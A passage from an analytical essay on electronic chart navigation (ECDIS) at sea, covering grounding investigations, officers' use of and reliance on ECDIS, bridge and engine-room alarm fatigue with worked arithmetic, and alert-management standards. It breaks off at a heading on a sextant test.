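| Muros, 2016 | The shoal on a detailed chart; the contour crossing half an hour before; the loss of speed | Master's approval; ECDIS route check, dismissed; danger alarms, disabled | Planning and monitoring |
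| Radiance of the Seas, 2022 | The extended pier, by radar or camera | Updating of the chart; clear meaning for the distances called | Planning and monitoring |
| Manawanui, 2024 | A ship holding its autopilot heading against every command | Emergency card; supervision; survey and navigation plans | Planning; diagnosis |
| Aratere, 2024 | That the ship had passed the point for the 3° turn | Training on the new steering system | Monitoring; then manual takeover, which the crew had never learned |

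Manual skill appears only in the last row, where it means knowing how to operate a button. None of these ships ran aground because an officer made a mistake fixing its position by hand. Investigators found that some officers did not use abilities they had (Muros, Radiance of the Seas) and others had never properly learned their equipment (Ovit, Aratere). Manawanui's crew had some of both problems. Investigators did not find in any of these cases that someone had lost the ability to do the task that was missed.

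That absence is only weak evidence against decay, because decay would be hard to detect in an accident investigation. The watch officers on Ovit and Muros were both 27. The second officer of Muros had qualified only in 2013 and had since worked for a company that had fitted ECDIS to nine of its ships. An officer with that career may have had little routine in manual navigation to lose.

The time available also varied widely. Ovit's chief officer had 25 minutes to find the mistake, the officer on Manawanui had about three minutes, and the crew of Aratere had less. Even on a slow-moving ship, a crew working that close to land has little time to think.

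### What accident reports cannot show

The cases above are all failures that investigators chose to examine. If Ovit's cadet had mentioned the lights and the chief officer had turned the ship, the same bad plan and silent ECDIS would not have led to a report. Even among investigated failures, few are groundings. They and strandings made up only seven of the 49 marine investigations the NTSB completed in 2025, according to *From Dali to Titan, NTSB Finds the Same Safety Problems Repeating* (Schuler, 2026).

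Silent alarms show why this matters. To the ships already mentioned, MAIB adds two more ECDIS groundings, of the CSL Thames in 2011 and the Commodore Clipper in 2014. Both ships had silent alarms too. The audible alarm was therefore off on at least five of seven ships: CSL Thames, Ovit, Commodore Clipper, Muros and Kea Trader, but not, so far as the summaries show, on CFL Performer or Kaami. It is tempting to conclude that silencing the alarm causes groundings. But suppose that *g* is the share of groundings in which the alarm was off and *p* is the share of all voyages on which it is off. The risk with the alarm off, relative to the risk with it on, is then

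[*g* ÷ (1 − *g*)] ÷ [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)].

With five ships out of seven, the first bracket is 2.5. What follows depends entirely on *p*:

| Voyages with the alarm off | Risk with alarm off, relative to alarm on |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 times |
| 50% | 2.5 times |
| 71% | The same |
| 90% | 0.28 times |

The reports give *g* for only a few ships, which are not a random sample, and they do not give *p*. MAIB called the switching-off of automated functions "potentially widespread", which is some evidence for the lower rows. Knowledge of how Ovit and its ECDIS worked gives good reason to think that a working alarm would have helped, and counting similar groundings adds almost nothing to that.

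Official tallies have the same gap. AMSA counted 11 groundings caused by navigational problems among the ships it regulated between 2016 and 2020, and its chart attributes 44% to inadequate passage planning. The underlying figures total 16 problems, seven of them planning failures, so some groundings must have had more than one. If each planning failure belongs to a separate grounding, poor planning played a part in seven of the 11, or 64%. Neither percentage measures how often equally poor plans end in a safe arrival. AMSA's inspection figures do not depend on an accident. Of 502 ship detentions from 2018 to 2020, 23 (5%) were for ECDIS deficiencies, all connected with officers who did not know the system. But inspectors detain ships with serious problems, so 5% is not the share of all ships whose officers do not know the system.

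Investigators seldom test what officers can do. The Ovit investigators came close when they showed the ship's officers the route-check page, which helped distinguish failing to look at it from failing to understand it. The Muros inspectors established that the second officer could find her way around the ECDIS menus. Neither inquiry reported whether anyone could plot three bearings. The Manawanui court wanted to judge experience but could not get an objective framework from the navy, so it relied largely on certificates and records. The Muros report's statement that ECDIS reduces basic navigational skills comes from a student's research into operators' experiences, not from the investigation.

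Routine inspections do not reliably catch these problems. Ten days before Ovit grounded, an inspector working under an oil-industry scheme examined the ship in some detail. The inspector reported an out-of-date book and a broken compass repeater, and described the passage plan as well prepared. That plan was for an earlier voyage, when the second officer was the navigator. Still, the inspection missed the silent alarm and the crew's poor grasp of ECDIS.

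### Does ECDIS prevent more groundings than it causes?

Many people in shipping are sure that ECDIS makes navigation safer. Sekine (2021), writing for a ship insurer in *ECDIS-related accidents and the human element*, sees "no doubt" that it has. The article examines the Muros grounding and lists common user mistakes, but it doesn't estimate the improvement or offer a way to do so. A joint British and Danish study also concluded that ECDIS contributes to safe navigation, though from the point of view of its users. Users can tell whether a tool makes their work easier, but they are less able to tell how many groundings it has prevented across a fleet.

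Measured estimates are much harder to find than confident statements. The way in which ECDIS became compulsory offers one possible method. The rules that MAIB reproduces brought in existing ships by stages: tankers of 3,000 gross tonnage or more from July 2015, for example, and cargo ships of between 10,000 and 20,000 from July 2018. A researcher could therefore compare groundings per ship per year before and after July 2015:

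effect of ECDIS ≈ change in the tankers' rate − change in the cargo ships' rate.

Subtracting the cargo ships' change would remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as better satellite coverage. The calculation would still need good records of when each ship began using ECDIS, because many owners did not wait for the deadline. Ovit was navigating by ECDIS in 2013, two years before the rule applied to it. Muros had carried ECDIS since 2011, although at 2,998 gross tonnage it was just below the minimum size at which the rule covers cargo ships. If many of the cargo ships had fitted ECDIS early, the comparison would understate its effect. Groundings are also rare, and crews do not report all the minor ones, so even a large benefit could be hard to distinguish from chance.

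Without such a measurement, the best evidence is how the accidents happened, and it leans towards ECDIS. Officers have also run aground on the Varne Bank through simpler mistakes. In 2006 the third officer of the Lowlands Maine fixed the ship's position, saw that it was back on its track, and forgot to change the heading, which pointed at the bank. An alarm for dangers ahead is designed to catch that kind of lapse. On Ovit and Muros, the ECDIS route check had identified the shoal that the ship later hit, a check that a paper chart cannot make. The harm came from burying one vital warning among 3,000, from a page that officers misread, and from letting crews sail with the alarms off. These failures support redesigning the equipment and checking that officers can use it much more strongly than they support going back to paper.

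## Observation and interviews aboard ships

After a decade of groundings on ships with ECDIS, MAIB and its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, went aboard ordinary ships to see how officers used it. Between February and July 2018, their investigators sailed on 31 ships of various types in European waters and interviewed 155 ECDIS users. MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*, the statement issued with the results in September 2021, says the study aimed to learn whether the accident findings held for the wider industry and, if so, why.

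The interviews were semi-structured, so the investigators had set topics but could follow up whatever an officer raised. While the study was still under way, Nautilus International, a seafarers' union, reported that each voyage had lasted between one and four days. Cardiff University researchers had earlier stayed aboard much longer. *The use of mandatory equipment on board cargo ships* (Sampson, Acejo and colleagues, 2016) describes 244 days at sea on eight ships and questionnaires from 2,500 officers. It has less on navigation because the project also covered lifeboats and oil separators, but the officers' opinions were similar. They found ECDIS useful, though some worried about relying on it too much, and many had not yet been trained to use it.

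### What officers valued

The officers in the joint study all agreed that seeing the ship's position live made navigation safer. Those who had worked with paper charts valued the time they saved by not having to keep plotting positions. According to the study's executive summary, which Maritime Cyprus reproduced, officers "presumably" spent that time keeping a lookout, watching traffic and checking the position by other means, but the investigators did not measure this. Nearly all the masters of ships without paper charts said they would not want them back.

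On some ships the paper chart was officially the main means of navigation and ECDIS was carried "for training purposes only". Officers navigated by ECDIS anyway and plotted occasional positions on the paper "for the record". An inspector seeing such a chart would think the officers regularly used their manual skills, much as the hourly positions on Royal Majesty's chart looked like checks.

### Planning and following a route

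Planners found it easier to plot a route on ECDIS than on paper. Their most common difficulty was with the safety contour, because ECDIS can use only the depth lines on the chart. Ovit, for example, needed 13.35 metres of water, but ECDIS would have used the 20-metre line. Water between those depths, including the whole of a channel 15 metres deep, would have appeared unsafe although the ship could cross it. Some officers found workarounds, and others ignored the contour.

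Some planners did not know how the safety contour differs from the safety depth, which highlights individual soundings shallower than a chosen figure. Those who did know seldom made full use of either setting, and kept to the company's standard values or to ones that had worked on earlier passages. Many also skipped the automatic route check or ignored its results, and checked the route by eye instead. The second officer of Muros did the same before her ship grounded.

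The investigators saw masters ask junior officers to change ECDIS settings for them, which they had almost never known masters to do with radar. Masters are supposed to catch a planner's mistakes, but a master who cannot change the settings is unlikely to notice that they are wrong.

Several masters, managers and pilots complained that officers stared at the screen instead of looking out of the window. The investigators' own observations only partly support this. In open water, such as the Bay of Biscay, officers seldom looked at ECDIS because the display hardly changed. A second officer on a service ship looked at it "nearly all the time" but thought they spent at least as much time looking outside as they had with paper charts, when every fix required a trip to the chart table. The complaint has more support near port, where a third officer on a cruise ship admitted to getting engrossed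 in the screen when checking buoys on a long approach.

### Checking the ship's position

Officers had two main ways to check the satellite position. They could plot bearings or radar ranges on the ECDIS, or lay the radar picture over the chart. If the satellite position is half a mile out, the radar's coastline appears half a mile from the charted one. According to a finding quoted in McPherson's *ECDIS shortcomings outlined in key MAIB and DMAIB report*, nearly all users with a connected radar thought the overlay was the quickest and easiest check. Plotting a fix on ECDIS was slower, and one master called doing it with a trackball "a bit of a headache".

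Inspectors did not always accept the overlay. Its critics objected that it does not produce a fix, that radar echoes are fuzzy, and that the overlay is hard to audit. The investigators replied that the same objections apply to parallel indexing, an accepted technique in which the officer watches whether a fixed object's echo moves along a line drawn on the radar screen. They wanted the overlay to be acceptable under the rules. Plotted fixes would then matter mainly on ships without a connected radar, or where the satellite position had already proved unreliable.

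This is a sensible way to detect a false position, but it does not maintain the skill of fixing a position by hand. Officers who plot fixes only after GNSS fails may be doing it for the first time in years, when they most need to do it well.

The published findings suggest why an officer might stop checking, but they do not include a count of how often officers made either check. According to IIMS's *MAIB and DMAIB publish report on ECDIS use*, a summary by a marine surveyors' institute, officers are trained to distrust ECDIS and keep verifying its position, yet they rarely find a significant discrepancy. Suppose an officer stands watch for eight hours a day, 180 days a year, and checks the position every half hour, making 2,880 checks a year. If the position goes wrong without warning once in ten years, the officer will make 28,800 checks to find one fault. Only users who had experienced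 such a failure, or had found gaps and errors in the chart data, fully appreciated the reason for checking. The study also reproduces a 2018 inspection note about a ship whose crew plotted no visual or radar positions on the way from Basra to the anchorage at Fujairah.

### Relying on other ships' reported positions

Ships also broadcast their name, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and ECDIS can show this information on the chart. Officers throughout the study used this display to track traffic. Nearly all regarded radar as the main tool for avoiding collisions, but some accepted without question the AIS figure for how close another ship would pass. One officer said, "Probably everyone uses AIS more than they should."

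Radar measures the distance to another ship directly, but AIS depends on that ship's own GNSS receiver. The investigators thought that some users had forgotten this because the figures were usually right. A third officer on a container ship compared the AIS position with the radar position, which would expose a fault in one ship's receiver. This check would not expose a false signal that shifted both ships' reported positions by the same amount, because the distance between them would still be correct. Comparing the coastline on the radar with the chart would reveal that error.

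### Why officers did not use ECDIS as intended

Designers and regulators expected officers to adjust ECDIS continually to the ship and the waters, so that it could warn them of danger. The investigators found that most officers used it as "a paper chart on a screen". A paper chart always shows the same information, but an electronic chart may hide a hazard or fail to warn of one if the officer has chosen the wrong settings.

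Part of the explanation is that officers did not know the equipment well. Most were confident with everyday functions but struggled to explain the safety settings, sensor errors or how ECDIS was connected to the rest of the bridge. Some avoided changing settings because they feared they could not restore them. Their structured learning seemed to stop once they could do the daily job, and they then asked the ship's planner for help rather than open the manual. More recent evidence suggests the problem persists. ADMIRALTY (2026), the UK Hydrographic Office's chart brand, reports that an insurer has carried out more than 5,000 knowledge assessments since early 2024 and still found safety settings that did not always match the charted depths.

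Most users had no formal training in detecting, diagnosing and responding to malfunctions. Some ships held drills, but these were usually discussions around a table, because masters were reluctant to disconnect equipment such as GPS. When the system broke down, most officers relied on technicians ashore.

The equipment and the rules were also at fault. The investigators concluded that designers had automated many warnings because they could, without fully testing them in different waters and with different crews. Inspectors still judged officers by paper-chart practice, and most colleges still taught it. David Appleton of Nautilus told McPherson that cadets spent weeks on traditional techniques and then had a week of ECDIS "tagged on the end".

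The officers with expert knowledge mostly worked for cruise and tanker companies that trained them thoroughly. This suggests that better training would help, although such companies may also attract better officers or buy better equipment.

### Lost competence or sensible adaptation?

The investigators mostly defended officers accused of overreliance. They attributed the overreliance to equipment that nearly always works, and the habit of watching the screen to displays that are hard to take in at a glance. If they are right, reprimanding officers will not achieve much.

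This argument is convincing for position checks. Officers with a connected radar gave up a slow check that almost never found anything and kept a quick one that would catch the same fault. Those who made no check at all are harder to defend, though their reasons are understandable. The argument is weaker still for the settings. Officers who did not know what a setting did had not made a sensible decision to leave it alone. They had never properly learned the system, and the investigators described users who were sceptical of functions they did not understand, yet had "unfounded confidence" in the information on the screen.

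The study also makes a stronger claim, that watchkeepers' paper-chart knowledge and skills "are eroding", which makes them less able to take over when ECDIS fails. Interviews and observation are poor evidence for this, though it may well be true. The study supports the claim largely by arguing that new officers will not have used paper charts at sea. As older officers retire, a fleet can lose a skill this way without any individual forgetting it. The new officers may have learned the manual methods at college but never practised them enough to become fluent.

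One second officer did describe a fading skill, but it was the use of ECDIS. Back on a cruise ship after leave, the officer was "a little slow" at redrawing a track but was already getting back into it. Such quick relearning suggests that the skill had decayed. The study did not compare any officer's manual fixes before and after years of little practice.

### Professional judgement

Norwegian SciTech News' *New technology may weaken seafarers' professional judgment* describes Norwegian researchers' interviews with 14 seafarers aged 22 to 62, who felt that procedures and automation left them less room to exercise judgement. "It's almost like you're not allowed to think for yourself anymore," one said. Torgeir Haavik, one of the researchers, argued that seafarers learn much of their practical work by doing it beside experienced colleagues, and that this learning is valued less under formal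 procedures. Following procedures is usually good enough, but it may not prepare seafarers for situations the procedures don't cover.

An officer who only follows a checklist gets no practice in deciding when something is wrong, which adds a cause that has little to do with satellite positioning. But a sample of 14 people is too small to show that judgement has declined. The joint study gives a reason to doubt that procedures themselves are the problem, because the tanker companies whose officers knew ECDIS best also had elaborate navigational procedures.

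Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, a doctoral researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, interviewed 31 seafarers on highly automated passenger ferries. They trusted autopilots and similar systems because they could turn them off whenever they wanted. They doubted that machines could show real seamanship in traffic or cope with emergencies. The interviews did not test whether the seafarers could take over when needed. The crew of Aratere also expected to regain control by pressing a button.

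Aalberg also analysed survey answers from about 2,000 captains and navigators, and found that those with the most professional pride were the most sceptical of technological change. This means that officers' opinions about whether machines are weakening seamanship are partly opinions about the worth of their own profession, though that does not make them wrong.

### What officers say about themselves

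In a larger survey, *From Paper to Digital* (TransNav, 2025), Hasanspahić, Brčić and colleagues analysed questionnaires that 154 active seafarers completed between December 2021 and December 2022. Of these seafarers, 84% agreed that ECDIS had made navigation safer and 3% disagreed.

Opinion was much more divided on whether modern navigation had reduced situational awareness (knowing what is happening around the ship) and caused over-reliance on electronic aids: 38% agreed, 31% were neutral and 31% disagreed. The paper's discussion wrongly attributes this belief to "most respondents". Even in a random sample of 154, the seven-point gap between agreement and disagreement would be within the margin of error of about 13 points. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through contacts, maritime agencies and LinkedIn. The question also combined two claims, so a respondent who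 accepted only one had no clear way to answer.

Respondents gave a median answer of 5 out of 5 both when asked whether they knew ECDIS well enough to use it "proficiently and flawlessly" and when asked whether they would benefit from more training. These answers are compatible, but the second makes it hard to treat the first as a measure of skill. Respondents were more willing to report mistakes by others, and 79% said they had witnessed a wrong order to the helmsman.

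People who have never had to work without GNSS have little basis for judging how well they would do it. In *Identification of Weak Links in the ECDIS*, Pipchenko, Burenkov and colleagues cut off the satellite position in a simulator, and only 11% of 105 certificated officers completed the task at the first attempt. The survey's respondents were different officers, so the figures do not show that any particular person was overconfident.

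### What short voyages can reveal

Officers may behave differently when they are observed, especially if the observers work for an accident investigator. An officer who normally skips position checks might make a few while observers are aboard. The checks that officers skipped in front of observers are therefore more informative than the checks they made.

Short voyages are also unlikely to include a serious fault. At four days each, 31 voyages come to at most 124 days at sea. Suppose that a ship's satellite position fails without warning once a year on average. The expected number of failures is then 124 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.34, and the chance of seeing at least one is

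1 − *e*^(−0.34) ≈ 29%.

Over the 244 days that Sampson and colleagues spent at sea, the chance of seeing a failure would be about 49%. Even then, they would have seen one crew deal with one failure. To find out whether officers could still fix a position by hand, the researchers would have had to ask them to do it, time them, and compare the results with GNSS.

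## Alarm records and the limits of human response to alarms

A researcher who spends a few days aboard will hear many alarms but will probably never see the satellite position fail without warning. Short voyages are therefore much better for studying how officers respond to alarms than how they cope with a false position.

### How alarm fatigue arises

The designer of an alarm has to choose between missing some dangers and giving some false warnings. Missing a danger is usually worse, so the designer picks a cautious limit, and the alarm often sounds when the ship is safe. A new officer looks into each alarm. After dozens of checks that find nothing, the officer starts silencing the alarm before checking, and later stops checking at all. Because a real warning sounds the same as a false one, the officer also silences the alarm without checking when the ship is heading for a shoal.

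This officer has not necessarily lost any skill. Asked whether the water ahead was deep enough, the same person could probably check the chart and answer within seconds. But the alarm is no longer news, so the officer doesn't ask the question. More practice at fixing positions would not help. (Alarm fatigue might eventually lead to skill decay as well, since an officer who silences alarms without investigating gets no practice at diagnosis, but that is conjecture.)

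Officers develop alarm fatigue when equipment warns them all the time. Automation complacency has almost the opposite cause, which is equipment that hardly ever fails. A single ECDIS can produce both, because the position it shows is nearly always right and its alarms almost never need action.

### Why a good alarm can be wrong most of the time

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common danger is, as well as on how good the alarm is:

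share of alarms that are true = (*p* × *h*) ÷ [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Here *p* is the share of situations that are dangerous, *h* is the share of dangerous situations in which the alarm sounds, and *f* is the share of safe situations in which it sounds. An alarm is "true" if there is a danger. An alarm that correctly reports that the ship has left its planned corridor still counts as false if the water there is deep and clear of hazards.

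Suppose that 1 situation in 200 is dangerous, and that the alarm sounds in 95% of dangerous situations and 10% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 situations, 50 are dangerous and produce 47.5 alarms on average. The other 9,950 produce 995. The share of true alarms is

47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 995) ≈ 4.6%,

or about one in 22. If each alarm takes a minute to look into, the officer spends 22 minutes for every real danger found. A perfect detection rate of 100% would raise the share only to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarms makes far more difference:

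| Safe situations in which the alarm sounds | False alarms per 10,000 situations | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 995 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 498 | 8.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 83% |

The table assumes that the alarm still catches 95% of dangers, which may require better sensors or charts. Simply moving the limit usually means missing more of them. Suppose a stricter limit reduces false alarms to 1% of safe situations but catches only 80% of dangers. The alarm itself is then worse at detecting danger, but an alarm only helps if the officer looks into it:

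dangers noticed through the alarm = *h* × share of alarms the officer looks into.

An alarm system that detects fewer dangers can protect a ship better if the officer looks into more of its alarms. If an officer looks into 40% of the noisy system's alarms, true and false alike, and 90% of the quieter system's, the officer notices 0.95 × 0.4 = 38% of the dangers with the noisy system and 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% with the quieter one. I made up the 40% and 90%, and an officer who can tell true alarms from false ones at a glance would do better with the noisy system.

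### Alarm counts from ships' bridges

For *Development of a Concept for Bridge Alert Management*, Motz, Hockel and colleagues (2009) recorded every alarm during voyages on six ships. Alarms averaged 4.4 an hour in open sea, 11.8 near the coast and 16.2 in confined waters such as harbours. About half the alarms either warned of a possible collision or reported that the equipment had lost track of another ship. On two of the ships, some of these alarms concerned vessels in a harbour on the other side of land.

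The most detailed recent counts come from Lloyd's Register, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. Its researchers collected the views of 65 officers on 15 ships, 31 of them bridge officers. No single log held all the bridge alarms, so observers had to sit on the bridge and write them down. They did this on only two ships, a pair of cruise ships less than three years old and built to the same plans. Schliemann-Haug (2024), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, gives the totals:

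| Voyage | Time observed | Alarms | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ship, Minorca to Mallorca | 15 h 49 min | 352 | 22 |
| Sister ship, La Palma to Tenerife | 15 h 42 min | 105 | 7 |
| First ship, through the Strait of Gibraltar at night | 2 h 41 min | 163 | 61 |

Alarms were most frequent on departure, on arrival and in busy traffic lanes, when the officers most needed to concentrate. On the first voyage, the observers could not tell whether 50 of the alarms came from the ECDIS or the radar, partly because the officers acknowledged them so quickly. In the Strait of Gibraltar, the rate peaked at 74 an hour on what the officers called a quiet passage. They navigated mostly by looking out of the windows, and guessed afterwards that there had been 50 to 70 alarms in all. Alarm fatigue would produce such a guess, but people are often bad at estimating counts, so the guess does not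 prove that the officers had stopped noticing alarms.

The difference between the sister ships is more useful than either total. The first ship used the ECDIS and radar settings in its company's policy, while the second used more relaxed settings ordered by its captain. The first ship also left through a long, narrow harbour entrance and met slightly more traffic, so the settings may not explain the whole difference.

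The captain of a cruise ship carrying more than 6,000 passengers wrote to the researchers about the problem. The ship's navigation equipment had produced 2,748 audible alarms and events in 14 days, or about 196 a day. On arrival in port, an alarm for leaving the route corridor sounded every 10 or 15 seconds on 12 unsynchronized displays, so loudly that the helmsman could not always hear orders. The captain had already reduced the alarms as far as seemed safe and feared that reducing them further would compromise the ECDIS.

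### Alarm floods in the engine room

Much more data exists on engine-room alarms, because engine-room computers keep logs. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025), a follow-up paper, analysed logs from 11 of the ships against IEC 62682, a standard for alarm systems in process plants. The standard's recommended maximum is 10 alarms in any ten minutes, which every ship exceeded. The best ship had a peak of 21 and the worst 4,691, or nearly eight a second. The ships did better on average rates, but fewer than half met the benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour, according to Riviera, a shipping news service.

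Three cruise ships built years apart averaged between about 1,850 and 2,500 alarms a day. Like the bridge officers, their engineers had trouble keeping count. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) describes a large cruise ship that averaged 105 alarms an hour, while its engineers estimated 22.

These logs contain more than 40 million entries from over 2,000 days. The Maritime Executive (2026) describes the entries as alarm events, but most of them cannot be alarms that sounded. Even 2,600 alarms a day, about the highest average for any of the ships, would total only 5.2 million over 2,000 days.

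The researchers chose ships for their good safety records and expected worse ones to have at least the same problems. But they visited no container ships or bulk carriers, and cruise ships carry a lot of equipment that other ships don't. A spa pool treatment plant alone set off 97,215 alarms in a year. The engine-room figures are therefore weak evidence of how many alarms a navigator on a cargo ship hears.

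### What officers do about the alarms

Officers in the joint British and Danish study of ECDIS named its many alerts as their most common annoyance. DMAIB and MAIB found that some officers left alarm limits unset or muted the sound, and some physically disabled the sounder when they could not mute it electronically. Others left the alarms on but routinely acknowledged them without investigating. The heads of the two agencies told McPherson that "most operators disabled the alarms or ignored alerts", although the study's conclusions do not give a count.

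In a survey by the Shipowners' Club, an insurer, quoted in the joint study, 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating because the alarms sounded repeatedly for no apparent reason. Among third officers, usually the most junior, 60% agreed, compared with 44% of masters. Either junior officers do this more, or they are more willing to admit that it happens.

Harbour pilots, who board many different ships, report much the same. The International Maritime Pilots' Association surveyed 632 pilots for its *Results of a Survey on Bridge Alert Management* (2026). 72% said that crews silenced more than 70% of alerts without acting on them, and 71% said that more than 70% of alerts were repeats for the same situation. Some described ships where one member of the bridge team had the job of silencing alerts. The pilots gave impressions rather than counts, those with complaints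 may have been more likely to answer, and the association wanted the results for its submissions to IMO. Pilots also see only the approaches to ports, where alarms are most frequent.

Even a needless alarm takes an officer's time. In *The Impact of Bridge Alerts on Navigating Officers*, Maglić and Zec (2019) used a simulator, a questionnaire and interviews to estimate that an officer spends 22.4 minutes and performs 64 separate actions dealing with alerts in an average watch. That is 9% of a four-hour watch.

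A large fault makes careful reading harder still. Of the 31 bridge officers in the Lloyd's Register study, 12 said that during a major fault or a demanding operation they always or mostly had to accept alarms without time to read and understand them. Only five said this never happened. Even a rested and conscientious officer cannot read several messages a second, so the problem is a limit on human capacity rather than a result of fatigue.

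### Why ECDIS warns of danger in safe water

When the line projecting the ship's movement ahead crosses the safety contour, ECDIS outlines the hazard in red and sounds a persistent alarm (ADMIRALTY, 2026). Lesser hazards get a silent yellow indication. Because the contour has to follow a depth line on the chart, a ship such as Ovit can trigger the alarm when it enters a channel that is deep enough for it. The ship is then on the "unsafe" side of the line, so the contour alarm may not warn of a shallower patch inside the channel.

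Tides add to the problem because the contour follows the charted depth. Water charted at 12 metres still counts as too shallow when a 3-metre tide has made it safe. Where surveys are old or sparse, the contour may also be in the wrong place. ECDIS also warns of some isolated dangers regardless of the officer's settings.

The number of unnecessary alarms also depends on how far ahead the system looks. At 12 knots, a six-minute look-ahead covers 1.2 nautical miles. In a winding channel, a line that long crosses the bank at every bend and sets off an alarm, even though the ship is going to turn. A shorter setting prevents many of these alarms but gives less warning in open water, so the officer should change it during the voyage. Motz and colleagues had expected officers to adjust their alarm limits in this way, but on three of the six ships nobody changed them. On almost all of the ships, the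 crew at times switched off the radar's alarm sound instead.

Officers cannot solve all of this with better settings. DMAIB and MAIB point out that hydrographic offices usually hold far more depth measurements than their charts show. A newer type of chart data, a fine grid of depths, would let ECDIS draw a contour at the depth the ship needs. IMO would have to change its performance standards before ECDIS could adjust that contour for the tide. Company rules are easier to change, and in IMPA's survey, 76% of pilots blamed company navigation policies for more than 70% of alerts.

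### The international standard

IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) is the main attempt to bring order to these alarms. IMO recommended that governments apply it to equipment installed from 1 July 2014. It ranks alerts by urgency:

- emergency alarms, for immediate danger to life or to the ship;
- alarms, for conditions that need immediate attention and action;
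- warnings, for conditions that are not yet hazardous but may become so;
- cautions, which appear on the screen without a sound and need no acknowledgement.

A central panel lists all the alerts. The officer can acknowledge many of them there, but must go to the relevant equipment for dangers such as collision or grounding, where the officer needs to see the situation before making a decision. The officer can temporarily silence every sound at the panel with one action. An alarm normally sounds again if nobody acknowledges it within 30 seconds, and the system must repeat an unacknowledged warning or raise it to an alarm within five minutes. The panel accepts only one acknowledgement at a time, which should stop an officer from dismissing a whole list unread, but also requires many button presses when many alarms sound at once.

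The standard limits alerts to one per situation "if practicable". It deals mainly with how alerts sound and look, and much less with whether each should exist. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that IMO's wider code on alerts has no numerical measure of total alert load, unlike the standards used in process plants.

Both cruise ships that Lloyd's Register observed complied with the bridge standard, but one had more than three times as many alarms as the other. Marine Link reports that, compared with nearly 20 years earlier, Lloyd's Register found 197% more bridge alarms per hour in open sea, 70% more near the coast and 6% more in confined waters. These figures give no sign that the standard reduced the number of alarms, though the comparison is very rough because the new figures come from two cruise ships. Newer ships also carry more equipment, so the increase doesn't show that the standard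 added alarms.

IMO is now writing a standard for engine-room alerts. According to IMPA, the sub-committee responsible rejected the approach used on the bridge and concluded that a better one was needed. In a statement to the meeting, IMarEST (2026), a professional body for marine engineers, argued that the bridge standard suits a room that is always staffed, whereas engineers come and go and have to trace faults through connected machinery. This difference may partly explain the sub-committee's decision. The bridge standard may be reconsidered next, since the *Excessive Bridge Alarms Survey* by IFSMA, an international federation of shipmasters, says that a paper on excessive alerts should go to IMO's Maritime Safety Committee in 2027.

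### Do fewer or clearer alarms improve response?

Crews can reduce the number of alarms. On one cruise ship, a researcher and the engineers spent seven days working on the ten most frequent ones and dealt with six of them. Those six had accounted for 101,925 alarms in the previous six months, about 21% of the total. The owner later dealt with the other four, which had accounted for another 121,600. These figures count alarms from before the repairs, so they are only estimates of the reduction. They also don't show whether the engineers responded better to the alarms that remained.

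*Increasing the Usability of Audio Alerts with Voice Instructions on Ship's Bridges* measured responses to alarms in a simulator. Pairs of operators handled a high-speed catamaran in sheltered waters while four different error messages came up at irregular intervals. The researchers timed how long the operators took to find each alarm, identify it and correct the problem. In the preliminary results, operators located and responded to alarms faster when a spoken message was added to the tone. But only 12 people were in the group that heard speech, and four alerts are too few to cause alarm fatigue. Operators might find the voice unbearable at 60 alarms an hour.

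The case for fewer alarms therefore rests on arithmetic and on what officers say and do, with little direct proof from ships, but it is still strong. A useful trial would reduce the alarms on only some ships in a fleet, then compare how quickly officers in each group responded to the same true alarm.

### When silence hides a true alarm

Some of the silenced alarms would have been true. In 2011 the officer of the watch on the CSL Thames turned towards shallow water to avoid another ship and was not watching the ship's position on the electronic chart display (ECDIS). The ECDIS gave a visual alert, but somebody had disconnected the sound. According to West P&I, a ship insurer, the officers did not know that the alert should have been audible. An audible alert is most valuable in this situation, when the officer is looking elsewhere. Before the Muros ran aground, its crew had also regarded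 a silent ECDIS as an advantage.

Leaving every alarm on can also hide a true one. A Lloyd's Register surveyor described a cruise ship that lost power at anchor, which set off at least hundreds of alarms. One showed that the propulsion levers were running on a backup battery. The engineers did not reset the supply, and as the battery ran down, the levers moved to full astern and the officer of the watch could not stop them. The ship went onto rocks and damaged its propeller. No one had suppressed the alarm that mattered, but the crew missed it among the others. This is a single second-hand account that does not name the ship.

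On the engine-room systems that Lloyd's Register studied, an alarm that an engineer silences but does not acknowledge may stay quiet if the fault goes away and comes back. During one cruise ship's departure, observers noted 42 alarms, 34 of which the watchkeeper silenced as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical, but the log recorded 106. Some of the alarms that the observers did not note had sounded at the same time as others, and some had not sounded at all because of earlier silencing.

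Repairing the cause of an alarm avoids this risk. Two of the most frequent alarms on the cruise ship in the seven-day trial concerned temperatures in its steam plant. The engineers found two valves fitted the wrong way round, so the automatic controls were doing the opposite of what they should. Raising the alarm limits would have silenced the alarms without correcting the fault.

When an alarm sounds on the bridge, there is often no fault to repair, because the ship really is close to land. Silencing depth and route alarms is easiest to defend near port, when a pilot and a full team are watching closely. It becomes dangerous later, when one officer is alone on the bridge at night and the alarms are still off. DMAIB and MAIB found it hard to understand why officers disabled alarms in coastal and open waters, where they sound less often and are more useful. A likely reason is that someone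 turned them off in port and nobody turned them back on, as with the echo sounder alarm on the Royal Majesty. If the ECDIS restored its alarms automatically once the ship was clear of the port, officers would not have to remember to turn them back on.

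## Tests of navigators' manual skills

An officer who silences an alarm without reading it may still know how to check the ship's position. The only way to find out is to have the officer do it and grade the result. Researchers have seldom tested merchant officers this way. The most direct recent attempt concerned the sextant, the instrument that GPS has displaced most thoroughly.

People disagree about whether officers still need the sextant. According to *When the technology crutch is kicked*, a discussion on the gCaptain forum, a non-governmental organisation proposed in October 2024 that IMO drop celestial navigation from the training standards as "an obsolete competence", partly because ships lack sextants.

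### A sextant test on 34 seafarers

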